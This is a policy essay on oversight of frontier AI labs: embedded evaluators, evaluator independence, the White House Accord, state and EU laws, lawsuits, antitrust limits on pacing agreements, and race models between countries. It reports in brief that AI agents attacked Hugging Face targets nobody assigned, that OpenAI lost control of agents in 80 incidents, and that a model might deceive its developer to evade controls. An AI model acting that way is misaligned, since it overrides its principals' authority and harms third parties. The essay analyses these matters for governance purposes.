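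Anthropic didn't stop METR from publishing this disagreement, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster.

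He has a point, because rivals can copy Anthropic's speedup only if they learn how it was done. But rivals that learn only that Anthropic sped up can still see that they may be falling behind. METR's review also came out about 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed, so the monitoring lag can be long even with excellent access.

### How independent are they?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The disclosure supports the general complaint, but doesn't establish that any of the six people at Anthropic has a conflict of interest.

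METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free use of their models. In *METR DFIR Role*, a very hostile article, Ottenheimer (2026) cites METR's own report as saying that METR used about $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and incorporated OpenAI's feedback on the report's tone and emphasis. The credits are worth less than 1 percent of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR said in August it had raised over six months, so that gift alone gives OpenAI little financial hold over METR.

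The donations are harder to assess. Gyges connects them to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Gyges says Coefficient's own main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

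Transluce publishes more exact figures. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. As of 3 November 2026, it had never done a paid evaluation. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and these donations might bias it against the company as easily as in its favor. Its policy is to disclose money from a competitor's employees alongside its findings, and to keep anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

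Some of the other evaluators have more obvious commercial ties. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The two companies already had a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, so Accenture also earns money when customers trust the models it evaluates.

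Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic could end METR's access if METR became too critical. More money could solve the staffing problem, but money from the companies would make evaluators less independent. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work.

Cotra suggests that evaluators publish their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can check whether they investigated properly instead of relying on their good character. A company would then gain less from choosing a friendly evaluator. She admits that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that some redactions are unavoidable. This is a good answer to the worry about social ties, but it is weaker when a company redacts as much as Anthropic did in November, because readers of that report have to trust METR's judgement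 on the most important points. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic is some evidence that its judgement can be trusted, although Anthropic still decides whether METR can return.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, were not among the six companies. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

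- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

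The structure is sensible because engineers have to answer to people who didn't build the controls, and directors can't easily claim that nobody told them about a problem. But the reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. A competitor might learn that Google had hired an auditor, but not what the auditor found.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The best argument for self-policing is that companies understand their systems better than governments do and can change their practices faster. Some legislators partly agree. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), from the lawmakers behind California's, New York's and Illinois's laws, urges the companies to negotiate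 a way to pace development that third parties could verify, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. It adds that such an agreement would not replace government action. Good rules are also hard to write while experts disagree about how to measure the risks, and the Accord leaves open turning its measures into law later.

Gyges replies that societies mostly allow self-regulation in entertainment, as with film and video game ratings, and not in industries that say their products could threaten human survival. That overlooks the American nuclear operators and brokerage firms described earlier, although government regulators oversee both. Under the Accord, if a company ignored its auditor and somebody told the public, the company would mainly risk embarrassment.

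The Accord may also have changed less than it seems. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited it when they announced their evaluators, but Amodei and Altman had already promised on 12 September to bring evaluators in. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, more demanding pledge. If so, the vague promise OpenAI made jointly with other companies may have helped it back away from Altman's clearer one.

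### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

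Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies with these duties, and far less for the leading ones. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. Companies might therefore not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

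SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks, so their obligations depend on how those frameworks are worded. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the wording was ambiguous. A company could try to avoid such disputes by writing a clearer framework, but also by writing one that promises less.

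New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state, which is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to handle these reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315.

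The EU's AI Act gives officials more power to check for themselves. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies whose models pose this risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice have between 2 and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. Most of this information stays with officials, although companies must also publish a summary of their training data.

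Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

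### California sues OpenAI

The most prominent enforcement action so far relies on older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53.

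OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the California attorney general's lawsuit singled it out for something every major AI lab had experienced (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in which OpenAI says it lost control of agents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. But the court could count violations differently, and the state is also asking for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and for any profits gained through it.

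### Who can keep a finding quiet?

| Arrangement | Who sees inside information | Who can keep it from the public | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Anthropic, in agreed categories | Public criticism by METR |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope | OpenAI, through scope, redactions and refusals to confirm | Assessors can disclose some of the limits |
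| White House Accord | Auditors and the board | The company | No legal penalty |
| SB 53 | State officials, who receive risk summaries and incident reports | Companies, by redacting published documents; the state, by keeping reports confidential | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | State officials, who receive incident reports | Companies, by redacting published documents; the state, by keeping reports confidential | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
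| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | Up to 3 percent of turnover, or limits on selling the model |

Embedded evaluators probably have the best chance of noticing that a company is breaking a promise, but they can't fine it. Governments can fine companies but often depend on what those companies report. Combining the evaluators' access with the governments' power to fine could make promises much more credible. In the earlier example, with a 25 percent chance of catching a lie, the penalty had to be worth more than 4 points. If evaluators raised that chance to 80 percent, any penalty above 1.25 points would be enough.

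But companies currently grant this kind of access voluntarily. According to the complaint, California learned of the 80 incidents from OpenAI itself. Fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from reporting incidents fully, and it could also lead them to let evaluators see less. Legislators could require access, as the EU does for its own officials, or reduce penalties for companies that report their failures promptly. If they reduce penalties, they would have to keep the full penalty for lying, or companies would also risk less by making false promises.

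## Can competing companies agree to slow down together?

Embedded evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but a careful company may still fall behind if its rivals keep racing. In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, and then some of their chief executives, said publicly that the companies might have to slow down together.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says this was probably because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

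### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of rival companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They said society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

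The programmer Simon Willison puts the number of signatories at 1,324. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An early count quoted by thezvi found 546 names from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google (about 2 percent). The share was much higher among well-known researchers. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, was notably absent.

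Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it was not simply a protest by staff against their employers. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

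Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, thought the wording far too soft. He said that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as much as AI experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people who disagreed about how bad the risks were, or whether it was time to act, could still sign.

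Axios called the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, since any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. But that is also true in a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the others do. In June, Anthropic had written that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If that is true, Anthropic is in a stag hunt and mainly needs evidence that its rivals are slowing down too. However, a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same thing in the hope that the others would stop first.

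### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to start slowing down. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

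Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the models of the time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is a useful addition to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which safety improves at a steady rate whatever the firms do. If he is right, the value of slowing down depends on whether researchers have models worth studying and use the time to study them.

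Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance unchecked. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said some steps might be much harder than others and that they didn't have to happen strictly in order.

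The law firm Holland & Knight gives an example of what companies might agree on. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it met specified alignment standards before going further. Amodei also suggested that companies could limit how much computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, and how much they use AI to improve AI.

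Altman and Hassabis agreed the same day that the pace needed to slow, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". On 13 September, Altman added that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new laws, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but warned against letting a few organisations control frontier AI.

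Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk didn't mention any particular policy. Amodei most needed help from the US and Chinese governments, but President Trump and China both rejected the slowdown, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concentrated on legislation instead of agreements between companies. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the five principles he proposed for companies at or near the frontier:

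- Companies would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or outsiders it had approved, would test models and audit companies. Officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Companies would have to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access.
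- After a large jump in capability, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. Officials could extend the wait.
- Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards. Otherwise, officials could stop their training or release.

States could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Anthropic is already testing a 14-day version of the waiting period and has delayed training its next model. During the wait, it can use the new model for safety and security research once it has judged that use safe. The proposed law would make the wait at least four times as long. Companies could presumably still use their older models to develop the next one, so the rule would slow self-improvement but not stop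 it.

thezvi supported the proposals but doubted that they had enough teeth, because a company that disliked the rules could write a risk report that satisfied them and revealed little. Representative Greg Casar wanted a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to impose one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

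### Why a slowdown might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering their possible benefits.

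A promise by rivals to develop or release models more slowly looks a lot like a restriction on output. It also restricts innovation, which the Justice Department has sued over before. In 1969 it accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year without a trial.

Safety may not be much of a defence against an antitrust claim. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that competition on price would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. A company's lawyers would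 still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss a court finds.

The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, more if each signs a separate contract with a common auditor that could trigger pauses across the industry, and the most if the companies make a formal agreement with each other.

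A formal agreement would be the most likely to work, because rivals trust a pause more if it includes firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. But these terms are also the best evidence that the companies have made an agreement.

Legal risk can also undermine trust between companies that would like to cooperate. In the earlier stag hunt, a company gets 4 points if both cooperate, and it needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will cooperate before doing so itself. If the expected cost of lawsuits takes half a point off that reward, the company needs to be 80 percent confident. If lawsuits take off a whole point, it needs to be certain.

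### What protection exists

Congress has reduced the risk for some kinds of joint work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research. Congress later extended it to joint production and, with narrower protection, to organisations that set standards. Courts must judge the joint ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues them over the work they disclosed can recover only actual damages, not treble damages.

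Two AI companies could use the Act to develop better tests for deception together. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' other research, as a pacing agreement would, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. Holland & Knight therefore says that laws like this one offer only partial protection. It suggests that companies involve the government, and that they may need new legislation.

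Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaborations between competitors, in which they said they would not normally challenge a research collaboration if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside it. An agreement among all the leading AI companies would have failed that test, but companies planning a smaller collaboration could have relied on it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new ones, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety, according to Felstead.

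CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver might not be enough, because the Justice Department and the FTC can say that they don't intend to sue but can't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Only Congress could reliably protect companies from federal, state and private lawsuits. A waiver for conversations also wouldn't cover an agreement to act on them.

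A useful antitrust exemption would have to say which limits companies could agree on and who would supervise them. It would also have to bar the companies from discussing prices or customers, and let new competitors take part on fair terms. Felstead wants conditions like these so that companies can't use the exemption as cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks it would be cleaner for Congress to require developers to stop at certain capability levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

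### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their central claim is that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

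The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages. If a court found that the slowdown had reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month, the trebled damages for 10 million subscribers over a year would come to $360 million.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Lehane's statement that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks as confirmation. They also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and Altman's refusal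 to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

Regulators have previously treated a public statement as an offer to collude. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which published advertising inserts for newspapers, used a call with analysts to offer its only major rival a truce on prices. The rival never accepted, but the FTC still took action against Valassis, which settled in 2006.

But the plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement. Executives can all think the industry should slow down without promising each other they'll do it, and "Dario is right" doesn't commit Musk to any particular speed. The weeks of joint work are better evidence, but the companies may have spent them on safety standards without discussing how fast to go. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, but it did so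 after its own agents had misbehaved, which is a good reason to pause even without an agreement.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies made up their safety concerns. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

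The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, a federal judge had refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would have been illegal.

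Whatever its outcome, the lawsuit gives executives a reason to say less about their plans. Talking in private instead would also be risky, because plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents if their case isn't dismissed. Companies could also face lawsuits for going too fast. On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

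### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Ordinary cartels also solve a prisoner's dilemma. Each member could make more money by undercutting the others, but they all do better if nobody does. They need trust, monitoring and punishment to keep the arrangement going, and antitrust law is designed to make it fail. A cartel and a safety agreement differ in how they affect everyone else, but they can look identical in the payoff tables used so far, which count only what the companies gain or lose.

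Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial races make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote his essay, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says more bluntly that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat".

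*Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, made a similar complaint about regulation before the September essay. It compares Amodei's earlier proposals to letting makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generics. The patent holders could make approval so expensive that no generic drug reached the market.

Amodei gave his critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that a careful company wouldn't lose ground to a careless one, but a leading company that wanted to keep its lead could say the same thing. A slowdown could also save every company money on training runs, even if it did nothing for safety.

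He partly answers the charge in his second essay. He asks for public rules, says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and wants to keep companies liable for harm. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would be exempt. Anthropic and OpenAI have also delayed some of their work with no guarantee that competitors would do the same. They gave something up by doing so, although the delays may also have improved their reputations and made their products safer to sell.

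The effect on competition depends on which rules a government adopts. A 90-day wait after each large jump in capability would mostly hold back the leaders and could help others catch up. Audits and secure data centres are expensive even for a small company, so rules that require them could keep challengers out. Karpf's question of who writes the rules is therefore a good one even for people who want a slowdown and trust Amodei's intentions.

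The public gains from a slowdown if it removes enough danger to outweigh the delayed benefits. Suppose slowing down costs customers $50 billion in delayed benefits and makes a $500 billion disaster less likely. The public comes out ahead if the chance of disaster falls by more than 10 percentage points. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the threshold falls to 1 point. Nobody knows the right numbers, and the companies that know most about the danger also have the most to gain from the decision.

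### What companies can do without a law

| Who acts | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Delay a model, admit evaluators, publish the conditions under which it would stop | Rivals don't have to follow |
| Several companies | Share jailbreaks and test methods, do joint safety research, develop standards, ask for legislation | Agreeing on training limits or release dates could be illegal |
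| Government | Impose waiting periods, block training or release, make every company within its reach comply | It can't directly bind developers abroad |

The line between legal and illegal coordination isn't always clear. A company can announce that it will slow down, but if it makes this conditional on its rivals slowing down too, the announcement starts to look like an offer. Companies can also work together on a safety standard, though a court might see a restriction on output if they agree not to release any model that fails it.

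Companies are safer asking for legislation together. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors can jointly lobby for laws, even laws that would reduce competition. But they can't necessarily stop work together to press for a law. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised their pay.

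Amodei and Altman may therefore disagree less than they appear to about the need for an exemption. Companies probably don't need one to compare safety tests or develop the standards Altman was discussing, but they may well need one to agree on the speed limit Amodei had in mind.

By early December 2026, the leading companies had not announced any such limit. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the employees' request for tools to pace AI, and both had given evaluators access. Six companies had signed the White House Accord, which carries no legal penalties. In June, Anthropic had written that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Altman and Musk specified none of these in their September replies to Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided on their own delays and can end them without asking the other.

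## Can the same norms bind governments that distrust each other?

A government that breaks an agreement with another government usually doesn't end up in court the way a company that breaks a contract can. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both countries accept its authority, and the UN Security Council, which is supposed to enforce the court's judgments, can't act if the United States or China vetoes the action.

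Governments also have more to lose by falling behind, because they fear losing a war, whereas a company risks bankruptcy. A company can mostly decide for itself how open to be, but an official who tells a rival country about a secret weapons programme can go to prison.

Rival governments have kept agreements that no court could enforce. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) give the example of START I, the arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. Both countries had been adding nuclear warheads to their long-range missiles for most of the Cold War, and both then reduced them to the roughly 6,000 each that the treaty allowed. It helped that extra warheads were of little use to a country that could already destroy the other, whereas a further lead in AI might be worth a great deal.

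### When a halt serves a country's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence argue that each country is better off continuing to race, whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine this argument with a model of two countries. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two also work for the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

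In the model, each country either races or pauses. A country that pauses can still win, and its AI is then completely safe. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which ruins both countries. The rest depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap (Δ), which is the leader's advantage in things like computing power and research;
- the winner's advantage (W), which runs from 0 to 1, so that a country gets 1 point if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does;
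- the cost of losing control (C), which both countries pay whoever caused the disaster;
- uncertainty about the prize (σ).

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, σ measures how much luck matters. They describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formula one country always wins. A σ of 0.1 is equivalent to a decisiveness of 10 in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The bigger change from earlier models is that C can be greater than 1, which means a disaster can be many times worse than losing to a hated rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than that.

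Suppose that the two countries are equally capable, that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−0.15/0.1)) = 0.82.

If both pause, each can expect 0.5 points. When C is 1, a country that races alone can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1), or 0.57, so it should race. When C is 10, it can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 10), or −0.53, so it should pause. The same formulas give the rest of this table:

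| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Pause if at least 79% sure the rival will |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Pause if at least 20% sure the rival will |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

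The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues call situations like it "Preemption". The two middle rows are stag hunts, which they call "Trust", and the bottom row is "Safe Harmony". For equal countries, Preemption changes to Trust when C reaches about 1.6, and Trust changes to Safe Harmony at about 8.9.

If one country is ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and C is 2. The leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, so it has little reason to take risks. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing alone, which is worth the danger. It would join the pause only if C were above about 3.6.

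A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier. If the loser kept 0.3 points (W = 0.7), a pause between equal countries could hold once C reached 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ helps almost as much, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

The result depends on how much a pause is worth to the two countries. If both pause, each gets 0.5 points because one of them still ends up with superintelligence, but safely. A halt that lasts for decades, or that removes only some of the danger, might be worth much less to them.

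It also depends on what leaders believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, as well as the safety institutes several governments have since set up. But a few people make the decision. Like the companies discussed earlier, two presidents who disagreed about the danger could make opposite choices no matter how much they trusted each other.

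### The case for racing

People who want the United States to race often accept that AI is dangerous but think a Chinese victory would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes several of them before arguing against them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

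Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, has said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to an opinion piece by the policy specialist Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express.

These views fit into Roussel and colleagues' model. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be exactly as bad as losing control of AI should set W at 1 and C at 0, since a country that loses safely then gets 0 points too. Racing alone is then worth 0.69 points, against 0.5 for a joint pause, so such a person should want to race even if the risk really is 15 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which of two disasters is worse, which can't be settled with the model.

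Supporters of racing also argue that AI could cure diseases and make people richer, so getting it sooner would be better. They say safety researchers may need advanced models to study and to help with their research. And they argue that if AI speeds up its own development, a country that is slightly ahead could soon be far ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing would endanger even the winner. The winning country could lose control of its AI, or a small group could use it to seize power. The race could also lead to war before anyone wins, because a government that believes its rival is about to gain complete military dominance has a reason to attack first. Companies don't face this danger, which grows the more decisive supporters of racing expect AGI to be.

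They also doubt that the first country with AGI could dominate everyone else. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they don't think China is certain to, and they argue that American policy can affect China's choice. American restraint can influence that choice only if China can tell whether the United States is holding back.

### Technology in return for restraint

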